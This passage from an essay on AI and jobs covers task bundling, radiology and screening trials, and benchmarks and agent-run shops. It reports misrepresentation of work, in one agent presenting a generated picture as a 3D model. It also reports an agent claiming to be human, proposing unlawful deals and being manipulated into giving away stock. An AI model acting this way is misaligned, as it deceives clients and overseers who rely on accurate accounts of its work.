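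With the strong bundle, the price falls only to $46, and the agency needs 43 people. Workers also keep 98 percent of what customers pay, compared with 86 percent after a split. Garicano and colleagues likewise conclude that bundling protects jobs and workers' share of revenue. But while a strong bundle keeps a person in the job, it doesn't guarantee that the firm needs as many people. In the example, seven people still lose their jobs because the AI assistant saves time. If it improved the advice instead and left the hours unchanged, nobody would lose their job.

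The example holds the wage at $30. In a real labour market, travel agents looking for work would push it down, unless few of them could do the job that remained.

### What makes a bundle strong

One thing that makes a job hard to split is that nobody knows in advance which tasks a customer will need. Garicano's example comes from his co-author Yanhui Wu, who spent time with a leading customer service firm in Hangzhou, China. After two years of using a specialised AI model, the firm still found it needed people to recognise what customers were not saying outright and to avoid the kind of exchange that ends up on social media.

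Giving routine calls to AI and delicate ones to people is difficult because a routine call can become delicate halfway through. One of the firm's senior managers said that separating them would mean constant switching between AI and people, and that "the coordination cost would be too high." This is one manager's judgement at one firm, and it explains why the firm still needs some people on the phones but not how many it needs.

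Tasks can also belong together because doing one makes a person better at another. An accountant who has prepared a client's accounts knows what to ask about that client's tax, but someone who has seen only a summary may not.

The last reason a task can be hard to split from a job is that people often cannot trace a joint result to one contributor. Garicano takes this problem from the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz. If an AI drafts a report, a person signs it and it turns out to be wrong, it may be unclear who is at fault. Garicano adds that banks, regulators and clients need someone to blame.

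Finding out who wrote each line and having someone answer for the result seem to be two different problems. A firm could solve the first by keeping a log, but the bank would still want a signature from someone it could sue. Better records therefore weaken a bundle only where the difficulty is finding out what happened. Where a law or a client requires a person to answer for the result, the unbundling cost stays high however well the AI writes. Garicano thinks that AI could in principle acquire the standing to make such decisions, but that the institutions for it do not exist.

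Booking a simple flight has almost none of these features. The traveller knows what she wants, the agent learns little from issuing the ticket, and anyone can check the dates. Rearranging a trip after a cancelled flight is different because nobody can schedule it and the right solution depends on what the traveller cares about. The bureau expects people to keep relying on travel agents for such problems.

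### Removing easy tasks and removing expert ones

Pay depends on how difficult the remaining tasks are as well as on how many remain. In *Expertise* (2025), Autor and Thompson ask whether the tasks that machines remove need more or less expertise than the ones they leave. Removing easy tasks makes the job more demanding on average, so fewer people qualify, pay rises and employment falls. Removing expert tasks lets more people do the remaining work, so employment rises and pay falls. This happens because experts can do the jobs of less expert workers, but not the reverse.

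Autor and Thompson give accounting clerks, whose wages rose while their numbers shrank, as an example of the first pattern, and inventory clerks as an example of the second. They found the same patterns more widely when they measured how the expertise that occupations require changed over four decades, as jobs gained and lost tasks. They separate the effect of this change in expertise from the effect of having more or fewer tasks, which moves employment in the opposite direction.

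Travel agents fit the theory fairly well. Websites took over the fare searches while agents kept giving advice, and the occupation became smaller and relatively better paid. Workers can still lose out as a group when this happens. In the invented agency, the 33 remaining people could each get a rise and still earn less in total than the original 50 did.

How hard a task is compared with the rest of the work can vary from job to job. Reconciling a bank account is among the simpler things an accountant does, but it may be the hardest part of an office assistant's week. If an agent took it over, the accountant's pay could rise and the assistant's could fall. An employer therefore cannot predict the effect on pay just from knowing that an agent can do the task.

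AI agents may take over more expert work than earlier software did, because they are not limited to tasks with explicit rules. Garicano mentions a nurse practitioner who, with AI support for diagnosis, could handle cases that used to need a doctor. This would help the nurse and patients who cannot get an appointment, but it would make the doctor's expertise less scarce. An accountant's expertise could also become less scarce if an agent interpreted the tax law and left her to collect the documents and explain the answer.

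### Whose pay goes up

Average pay can rise when lower-paid workers leave, even if nobody gets a raise. Suppose an agency has five agents who earn $700 a week and five who earn $1,100, for an average of $900. If the five lower-paid agents leave, the average becomes $1,100. The travel agency figures are also averages, so some of the rise from 87 to 99 percent may have come from lower-paid agents leaving.

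Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, tried to estimate how much this matters. In their model, a worker has to do all the tasks in an occupation, including those she is bad at. When a machine takes over one task, she spends proportionately more time on the others, a change they call job transformation. A travel agent who spends 50 percent of her time on booking, 30 percent on advice and 20 percent on problems would spend 60 percent on advice and 40 percent on problems if booking were automated. This helps agents who were slow at booking but good with clients, and hurts those who were quick at booking but bad with clients.

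For their estimates, Freund and Mann needed to know how good people are at particular tasks. No survey records this, so they inferred it from wages and choices of occupation in a long-running American survey. Economists and software engineers both write code, for example, but economists also write papers. If someone has done both jobs, her wage as an engineer shows how well she codes, and once that is known, her wage as an economist shows how well she writes. Freund and Mann also grouped about 19,000 O*NET tasks into 38 kinds and had a language model estimate how much time each occupation spends on each kind. In only 2 percent of occupations did one kind take up more than half the time, so jobs like data entry seem to be unusual.

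They then simulated what would happen if language models automated the tasks most exposed to them, mostly information processing. Average wages rose in the most exposed occupations, such as office and administrative work, but largely because different people were now doing the jobs. Workers who had chosen those jobs because they were good at processing information left for their next-best occupation and took large pay cuts. Those who were better at dealing with customers or coordinating others stayed and earned more. The biggest gains went to people who had avoided office jobs because they were bad at the tasks AI now did.

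This result is a projection. The 2025 version of the model also holds the price of each occupation's output fixed, although cheaper AI would probably lower some of those prices. Freund and Mann have since extended the model to the whole economy. The result is still a good reason not to treat the remaining travel agents as typical of those who had the job in 2000. To find out whether losing the booking work was good for agents, we would need to follow the ones who left.

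### Redrawing the jobs

The discussion so far assumes that a job's tasks are fixed and that the firm decides only whether to give one to an AI. But firms can also move the remaining tasks between jobs. Direct evidence on how AI shifts tasks between jobs within real projects is still limited, as *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) notes, so most of what economists can offer is theory.

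Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, explains how firms group tasks into jobs as a trade-off between wages and handovers. A job's most expert task sets its wage, so a firm that gives an expert easy work pays expert wages for it. But if the firm gives the easy work to someone else, that person has to reconstruct what the last one did. In this model, automation splits a job when the machine has a standardised interface, and it can broaden the job when running the machine requires knowledge the worker already has. Flight booking is close to the first case, since a website needs little more than names, dates and airports. A machine that drafts tax advice may be closer to the second if only the client's accountant can tell it what matters.

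AI can also change these boundaries without taking over any task. If it can summarise a client's file well enough for a second accountant to pick it up quickly, the firm can divide the work differently. Gans finds that gradual improvements of this kind shift tasks between jobs much more than they reduce costs, so a worker's week could change considerably even if the firm's costs change little.

A strong bundle may therefore not stay strong. In the travel agency example, an unbundling cost of $25 kept the job whole. Suppose a newer system reads the adviser's notes before it books, so that fewer clients end up in the wrong hotel and the unbundling cost falls to $10. Splitting the job now costs $42 instead of $57, which is less than the $46 for an agent with an AI assistant. The agency should now split the job, even though the AI is no better at booking. The Hangzhou firm might reach the same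 point if its AI became able to detect early that a customer is upset and pass the call on with a good summary. Better AI does much less to remove a legal requirement for an accountant's signature.

Easier hand-offs favour narrower jobs, but AI can also make jobs broader. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) calculates a job's wage bill by multiplying the total skill its tasks require by the total time they take. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that keeping a client's books requires a skill level of 1 and takes three hours, while advising her on tax requires a skill level of 3 and takes one hour.

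- **One person does both:** (1 + 3) × (3 + 1) = 16. This is expensive because the firm pays for an adviser's skill while she enters receipts.
- **A clerk and an adviser share the work:** 1 × 3 = 3 for the clerk, and 3 × 2 = 6 for the adviser, who needs an extra hour to read what the clerk did. The total is 9, so the firm employs both.

Now an AI agent keeps the books, and a person only has to check them, which takes half an hour and a skill of 0.5. Employing two people costs 0.25 + 6 = 6.25, while employing one costs 3.5 × 1.5 = 5.25, so the adviser does the checking and the firm no longer needs the clerk.

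Similarly, in Gans's model, the forces that protect the most expert job can also eliminate the less expert job that used to include the automated task. This complicates the claim that losing a task does not by itself end a job. The client still wants her books kept and a person still has to check them, but that person is now the accountant instead of the bookkeeper.

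## Radiologists: software reads scans and a doctor signs the report

Radiologists interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images, and like auditors, they sign their conclusions. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

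The ten years have passed, and the United States has about 10 percent more active radiologists than it had at the start. Their average pay rose 9 percent in a year to $571,000 in 2025. A recruiting platform counted 7,469 job postings in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. American hospitals did not take Hinton's advice about training either. Mousa points out in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that they offered a record 1,208 places to new radiologists in 2025.

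According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, Britain has 32 percent fewer consultant radiologists than it needs, a gap of just over 2,300 doctors. The college measures the gap against what it considers safe and effective care, not by counting vacancies; 38 percent of British departments had a hiring freeze in 2025.

AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reported that Hinton conceded in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He had meant only image analysis, and he thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Gans, who was in the audience in 2016, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would read the images from his advice to stop training radiologists. The advice follows only if reading images is nearly the whole job and there is no other reason to keep a doctor in the role.

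### How much of the job is reading

Langlotz (2025), in *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, averaged two studies in which observers timed radiologists at work:

| Activity | Share of time |
|---|---|
| Performing and interpreting studies | 66.7% |
| Choosing how to scan each patient | 5.5% |
| Talking to technologists and nurses | 3.9% |
| Talking to other radiologists | 3.7% |
| Talking to the doctors treating the patient | 3.3% |
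| Answering questions about orders | 0.7% |
| Talking to patients | 0.2% |
| Other work | 6.8% |
| Personal time | 9.1% |

The Royal College's own list of duties also includes teaching, research, radiation protection and overseeing AI.

Mousa gives a much lower figure for reading, 36 percent, from a 2012 study of three hospitals. That study looks like one of the two that Langlotz averaged. The other followed a single trainee specialist, and Langlotz's category also includes performing procedures, which may explain much of the difference. Neither figure describes radiologists who work from home and read images all day, as one of Mousa's readers objected.

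If software did all the reading and the number of scans stayed the same, nearly two-thirds of the work would remain by Mousa's figure, but only about a quarter by Langlotz's.

The table also casts doubt on a popular explanation for why radiologists still have jobs. Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a computer can't hold a crying patient's hand. That is fair for her own work, which consists of procedures on patients, but the 0.2 percent in the table amounts to about one minute of an eight-hour day.

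### Replacing the second reader

The strongest evidence on delegated reading comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard double reading or reading with AI. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

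Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, brings together the results from the trial's several publications:

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

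The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent, which implies that roughly 12 percent of the mammograms in the AI group still had two readers. The AI replaced the second reading of most mammograms, but a doctor still read every one, and doctors still decided whether to call a woman back.

Interval cancers, which appear between screenings, are an important check because they include cancers that screening missed. The trial in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) aimed to show that the interval cancer rate with AI was at most 20 percent higher than without it. The estimated rate was 12 percent lower, with a plausible range from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The trial therefore met its goal, but it did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support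 in breast cancer screening* slightly overstates the result with its headline about fewer missed cases.

The rise from 73.8 to 80.5 percent comes mostly from finding more cancers at screening, and some of those might never have harmed anyone. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither such overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. Still, this was a large randomised trial of real screening, which is much better evidence than a comparison of software with doctors on a stored set of images.

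A clinic where only one doctor reads each scan could not get the same reduction without removing that doctor. The result may also differ with newer software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on past mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 percent. But both versions gave that score to only about 45 percent of interval cancers, so more than half of these hardest cases would have gone to a single reader.

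In ordinary hospitals the savings have been smaller. The Royal College found that three-quarters of British radiology departments use AI, and over half use it to help interpret images. Nearly three-quarters of those using it to interpret images see no effect on their workload. At the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, the median time to report a chest CT scan fell from 21.3 to 18.2 minutes after AI arrived, according to AuntMinnie. That would save about half of one radiologist's working time each year, though emergency scans took longer. The study compared one year with the next, so other changes at the hospital could account for some of the difference.

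### When doctor and software share a case

MASAI saved work by removing a reading. Earlier software added prompts to a reading that a doctor was already doing, and it performed badly. American regulators approved such software for mammograms in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, later paid radiologists $7 extra per mammogram for using it. Mousa describes a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, in which doctors at the seven clinics that adopted the software performed 20 percent more biopsies but did not find more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

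In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had professional radiologists assess cases with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the AI predictions did not consistently do so. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated its predictions as independent second opinions, although they and the AI were partly relying on the same information. Because of these mistakes, many cases were better left to either the AI or the radiologist alone than shared between them.

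The software in that experiment is now outdated, but the difficulty isn't confined to old systems or to images. Sánchez describes a later trial in which doctors scored 76 percent on written cases with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and rely on AI too much. An employer who adds a human check to an AI's work cannot assume that the two together will do better than either alone.

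Dividing the cases is difficult because somebody has to decide in advance which ones can go to the AI. This is easier in screening than in most of medicine because about 97 percent of mammograms are normal.

### Approved readings with no doctor

In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara obtained European certification for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without any radiologist looking at them. At least one radiologist has to read each of the rest. Vara also monitors each clinic's equipment, cancer detection rate and recall rate, and its system returns the clinic to full human reading if these move outside set limits.

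This kind of monitoring can reveal that the software has started to perform badly, but it cannot identify the woman whose cancer the software has just missed. In its account of the certificate, Vara explains the monitoring at length but does not say who would compensate her.

The evidence is also indirect. Vara relies on PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women in which radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, compared with 5.7 without it. But two readers still examined the mammograms, and the radiologists chose when to use the AI, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. So PRAIM did not test the arrangement that regulators have now approved. No screening programme has to adopt it, and Vara does not expect immediate adoption.

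Regulators had already given similar approvals outside breast screening. In 2022, European regulators cleared the tool ChestLink to report healthy chest X-rays, as *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU* reported. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR in 2018 to detect eye disease in people with diabetes. In a trial of 900 patients, it correctly identified 87.2 percent of those with the disease and 90.7 percent of those without it.

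Removing the doctor can require limits on how the software is used, as it does with IDx-DR. The patient must be an adult with no earlier diagnosis of the disease, and the photographs must meet a fixed standard. If they are too blurred, the software has to stop and refer the patient to a specialist. The manufacturer still answers for the result, since it agrees to reimburse the clinic for damages caused by the software's errors, provided the clinic has followed the instructions.

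### The O-ring model

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) explains how a radiologist's remaining work could become more valuable even if software took over more of the reading. The name refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The economist Michael Kremer built a model around this idea, in which the qualities of all the tasks multiply, so one bad task spoils the rest. For example, a perfect reading is of little use if the hospital scanned the wrong part of the body.

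Imagine a radiologist with four tasks: choosing the scan, reading it, advising the treating doctor and taking biopsies. She spends a quarter of her time on each, and the quality of each task equals the share of her time it gets. Her output is then

0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0039

Now a machine takes over the reading and does it exactly as well as she did, at 0.25. She has a third of her time for each of the other tasks, so their quality rises to 0.33:

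0.25 × 0.33 × 0.33 × 0.33 = 0.0093

Without rounding, output is about 2.4 times what it was, although the machine reads no better than she did. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. If machines of the same quality go on to take the other tasks, the results are less intuitive:

| Tasks done by machine | Quality of each remaining human task | Output compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
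| 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 4 |
| 4 | none left | 1 |

The third machine adds nothing, and the fourth cancels all the gains. By then the radiologist spends her whole day on one task, and a machine would have to do it perfectly to match her. Partial automation can therefore raise a worker's value. For the same reason, Gans and Goldfarb think that indices that add up exposed tasks one at a time overstate job losses, at least where tasks depend on one another like this.

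The numbers in the example are invented, and the size of the gain depends on strong assumptions. One is that quality rises in direct proportion to time, but a doctor who spends twice as long on a biopsy probably doesn't do it twice as well. If quality rose only with the square root of time, the first machine would multiply output by 1.5 instead of 2.4. Another assumption is that the machine needs no supervision. If the radiologist has to check its readings, she gets less time back.

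The multiplication depends on an unstated assumption that the radiologist keeps the time she saves. I expect hospitals to break this assumption first.

A hospital could instead send her more patients and keep quality the same. Each radiologist would then handle a third more patients, and the hospital would need a quarter fewer radiologists unless demand grew. Jeff Chang, a doctor who co-founded a company that drafts radiology reports with AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that radiologists face more studies every year for lower fees. Under that pressure, any time saved seems more likely to go into more scans than into longer biopsies.

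### Why radiologists still have jobs

Doctors still read nearly every scan, so radiologists have not yet lost the task that Hinton had in mind. Gans finds their survival reassuring for other workers, since radiology was a job at obvious risk, but we can learn little from it about what happens to a job once its central task has gone. Radiology software is plentiful, accounting for 76 percent of the 1,430 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. Many of these tools look for only one condition in one type of image, and their accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points at a new hospital.

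Demand for scans has grown quickly. A Vancouver hospital that replaced film with digital images found that its radiologists became 27 percent more productive on X-rays and 98 percent more productive on CT scans, but it laid nobody off. Americans had 60 percent more imaging per insured patient in 2008 than in 2000, partly because faster results made scans more useful. Ageing populations also add to demand, and emergency doctors order scans partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, as Issue Number One (2026) reports.

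It is less certain that demand for imaging will grow enough to offset the hours AI saves. Langlotz estimates that AI could cut the hours needed for a given amount of work by 33 percent within five years, with a range of 14 to 49 percent. Most of the saving comes from drafting reports and from leaving normal X-rays and mammograms to software. He expects growth in imaging to more than offset this saving, but his figures leave the outcome close. The number of CT and similar scans nearly doubled in a decade, which is about 41 percent growth in five years. If that growth continued, total hours would fall by about 6 percent (1.41 × 0.67 = 0.94). Langlotz considers his estimate an upper limit because not every hospital will adopt every tool, but much of it rests on his own judgement, since nobody has measured AI's effect on many of these tasks.

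**Regulation** could change faster. The FDA requires much stronger evidence for software that works without a doctor than for software that assists one, and Medicare pays for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. These rules would keep a radiologist employed even if she added nothing to the diagnosis. They are also the easiest protection to remove, as the European approvals show, and they have already begun to weaken for clearly normal screening images.

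**Liability** remains after a regulator approves a product. Diagnostic errors account for roughly a third of American malpractice payouts, and a software fault could harm many patients before anyone noticed. Some insurers therefore cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed. A hospital that wanted to skip that review would need someone else to bear the risk, as the maker of IDx-DR does. That is easier to arrange for the one eye disease IDx-DR detects than for everything that might appear on a chest scan.

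Tasks other than reading scans protect radiologists unevenly. Langlotz assumes software could save 60 percent of the time they spend choosing how to scan patients and 30 percent of the time they spend talking to technologists. Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026) summarises the case for calling radiology a strong bundle, which is that radiologists also talk to patients, consult surgeons and decide hard cases. The case is most convincing for interventional radiologists, who use images to guide instruments inside the body. Britain has 27 percent too few of them, and half of its interventional services are not available around the clock.

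## Freelance projects and a shop handed to agents whole

Travel agents lost one task to websites, and radiologists have handed over only part of their reading. Some people who build AI expect it to take over far more work at once. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) quotes this forecast and adds that Amodei would "bet pretty strongly against" new jobs making up for all the losses. According to Silicon Continent, Amodei named finance, consulting, law and technology as fields at risk when he spoke on Fox News.

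Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, gave a shorter timeline. He told the Financial Times in February 2026 that most of the tasks people do at a computer would be "fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months", which means by August 2027 at the latest. His examples were lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff.

Amodei's forecast counts only junior jobs, while Suleyman's remark covers tasks at every level of seniority and includes no figure for job losses. Both forecasts could come true even if agents took over tasks rather than whole roles, because a law firm that needs half as many hours of junior work can hire fewer juniors.

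Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, a company that lets AI agents run real businesses, thinks established firms should worry about competitors with "basically no humans in them" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). He roughly estimates that AI can already replace the people who run a vending machine business, and is about two years from doing so at a company like Walmart and five years in health care. If he is right, agents will take over all tasks, and the order in which they do so will soon matter much less.

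### One deliverable at a time

OpenAI's test GDPval covers 44 occupations that contribute heavily to the American economy. OpenAI's economists looked for the tasks that take up the most time in each occupation, and experienced professionals turned them into 1,320 test tasks, which take a person seven hours on average. Expert judges then compare the AI's work with a professional's and pick the better one or call it a tie. In March 2026, on a subset of 220 tasks, GPT-5.4 won or tied 83 percent of the time, as Tawil reports. (The measure is a little generous, since a model that tied every time would score 100 percent.)

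Some newer scores come from GDPval-AA, a variant that gives models points. The software company Vellum lists 1,853 points for Claude Fable 5.1 and 1,824 for Claude Opus 5. These points rank the models but don't measure how often either one matches a professional, so the March figure is still more useful to an employer.

Even the 83 percent figure covers only single pieces of work. An expert had already written each brief, so the model did not have to find out what the client wanted. Drafting the property manager's annual budget would make a good GDPval task, unlike persuading the building's owner to accept it or explaining in October why the boiler has used up the repair fund.

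### Complete freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index uses larger pieces of work. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale Labs built it from freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, any files the client supplied and the finished work of a paid professional. One client wanted a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company and supplied only the voiceover.

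Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's. The score is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
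| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% |

The four highest scores come from Anthropic's model page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, and the others come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

Some of the early rise came from better equipment. When the Center for AI Safety tested Fable 5, it gave the agent up to 24 hours per project, a computer with more than 30 professional programs and a $150 budget. It also added a second agent to criticise each draft as a demanding client would, because agents tend to overrate their own work. But better equipment probably can't explain the jump from 17.9 to 41.3 percent between two versions of Fable.

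The work is hard to check. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model it should have rendered was crude and misshapen. A client who looked only at the picture might have paid for the work.

An automated judge did not solve this problem. After calibrating one on older models, the Center for AI Safety found that it passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3 percent. It ranked the AI models in roughly the right order but badly overrated the new ones. Judging a 3D model properly requires opening it in the right program and inspecting it, and agents are still weak at using such programs.

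So a client who sends projects to an agent also has to pay a person to look at the results. Trying the agent first saves money if

success rate > (cost of the agent + cost of checking) ÷ the professional's fee

Suppose a freelancer charges $600, the agent costs $150 and checking its work costs $60. If the freelancer is hired whenever the agent fails, the agent has to succeed more than 35 percent of the time to save money. At Fable 5's rate of 15.8 percent, the average project would cost $210 + 0.842 × $600 = $715, which is more than hiring the freelancer from the start. At 41.3 percent it would cost $562. But if checking cost $200, the agent would need to succeed more than 58 percent of the time. This assumes that the checker catches every bad result and that a failed attempt is worth nothing.

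Freelance projects are also unusually easy to separate from the rest of a business, because someone has already written a brief and decided that a stranger can do the work. The test leaves out the employee who wrote the brief, chose the freelancer and will hear the complaints if the advertisement fails.

### How long a task can be

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete. It times skilled people on each task and then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The curve has roughly this form:

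chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)<sup>k</sup>)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If k = 1, for example, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would complete 90 percent of three-hour tasks, 50 percent of 27-hour tasks and 25 percent of 81-hour tasks.

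METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks, up from about one hour in March 2025. METR estimates that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten in a year. The longest horizon now exceeds three working days, while full delegation peaked at 12 minutes in the Agent Delegability Index.

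METR's tasks are largely software work, and the 27-hour result comes from tasks with answers that METR can check, so a long horizon does not mean that a model can do half of all three-day tasks in an office. On freelance projects, the Center for AI Safety found that agents' success did not fall as the human working time rose. Agents could finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or play-test a fast video game, which a skilled person can do quickly. How long a task takes a person is therefore a poor guide for an employer choosing among different kinds of work.

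These results weaken one version of the claim that agents take tasks and not whole roles, namely that agents can manage only small tasks. An employer can no longer rule out delegating work just because it takes a professional several days. But in all three tests, someone other than the agent decided what the work was and when it was finished. A shop manager has to make such decisions every day, as part of a job that is ongoing.

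### The fridge in Anthropic's office

In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The agent, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on the office messaging system. Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. They also secretly posed as the wholesaler, so the agent had no real suppliers.

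The agent that ran a shop in Anthropic's *Project Vend* lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent only said it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and, for a while, told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25 percent discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced the end of discount codes but was offering them again within days. For about a day, it also insisted that it was a person and would deliver orders in a blue blazer.

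The tasks in running a small shop are not difficult individually. The agent quickly found suppliers for unusual products and refused orders for harmful items, but it did not reliably retain lessons from one day to the next. That weakness matters a great deal in a shop, though little in a freelance project.

Anthropic's December follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), describes a much better business. Newer models ran it, and the agent could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records and take payment before ordering. Anthropic also made the agent look up prices and delivery times before quoting them, and considers this one of the most effective changes. Weekly losses became rare, and the shop expanded to New York and London.

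Giving the agent a boss was less successful. Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 percent. But the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and sometimes spent the night exchanging messages with Claudius about "eternal transcendence". Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks they shared many weaknesses.

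The critic in the freelance test did help, even though it was also an AI checking an AI. One difference is that the critic compared a finished file with a written brief, while the chief executive had to decide how generous to be to a customer with a persuasive story. An employer should probably expect more from an AI reviewer when it is checking finished work against a written brief.

People still delivered the goods, filled the shelves and approved every purchase, since the agent could not make payments. They also stepped in when it was about to break the law. It agreed to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, which an American law of 1958 forbids, and it offered an employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal test the agent. They talked it into giving away everything in stock,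 including a games console and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

By June 2026, Petersson said of the office vending machine, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." He runs the company behind it, so he is not a neutral judge, but the agent does seem to have improved since the first month. It still struggled when many people wanted things at once. In a trial with about 25 journalists at Fortune, an Andon Labs agent refused requests for firearms and recognized that a letter from a hotel was forged. It also lost track of several orders, recorded some as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything only the night before the event.

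### A shop and a café with staff

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco. The company signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and the goal of making a profit. Luna chose the name, the stock and the opening hours, hired the staff and watched the shop through security cameras. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that soon after the opening Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

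Schäfer reports in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that after about four months, the shop had sold 800 items for roughly $25,000 and spent about $26,000 on AI computing alone. That is more than $32 of computing per item, before rent, wages or the cost of the goods. At that rate the agent would cost $78,000 a year, which is not obviously cheaper than a human manager. About $62,000 of the original money was left.

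Andon Labs had meant to hand over the manager's whole job, but parts of it came back to people:

| Part of the job | What the agent did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | Set them, and told customers to phone and ask | Put price labels on the goods against its instructions |
| Local suppliers | Negotiated terms with artists and traders | Found them and introduced them |
| The shop floor | Sent instructions based on camera images | Did the physical work and ignored instructions that made no sense |
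| Permits | Failed to get approval for the awning and the sign | |
| Staff | Recruited them, planned shifts and wrote an attendance policy | Reminded it of the policy and carried out a dismissal |

Felix Carson, who works there, thinks a human manager would have got the permits long ago. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes his remarks to IEEE Spectrum, in which he compared Luna to a checklist and added, "It's almost like I'm running the store." One item on the checklist was to pick up a loose coaster, which was actually an electrical cover built into the floor. He also called Luna a "decent manager" that was flexible when staff needed time off.

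The agent's errors mattered less because Carson was there to correct them, so it is hard to say how well the agent ran the shop. If he is right, Andon Labs divided a manager's job and gave the shop assistant the parts that required judgement on the spot, which broadened the assistant's job.

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in April, with an agent called Mona that ran on Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, opened accounts with wholesalers and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. The permit qualifies the San Francisco result, because an agent evidently can sometimes get one from a city government.

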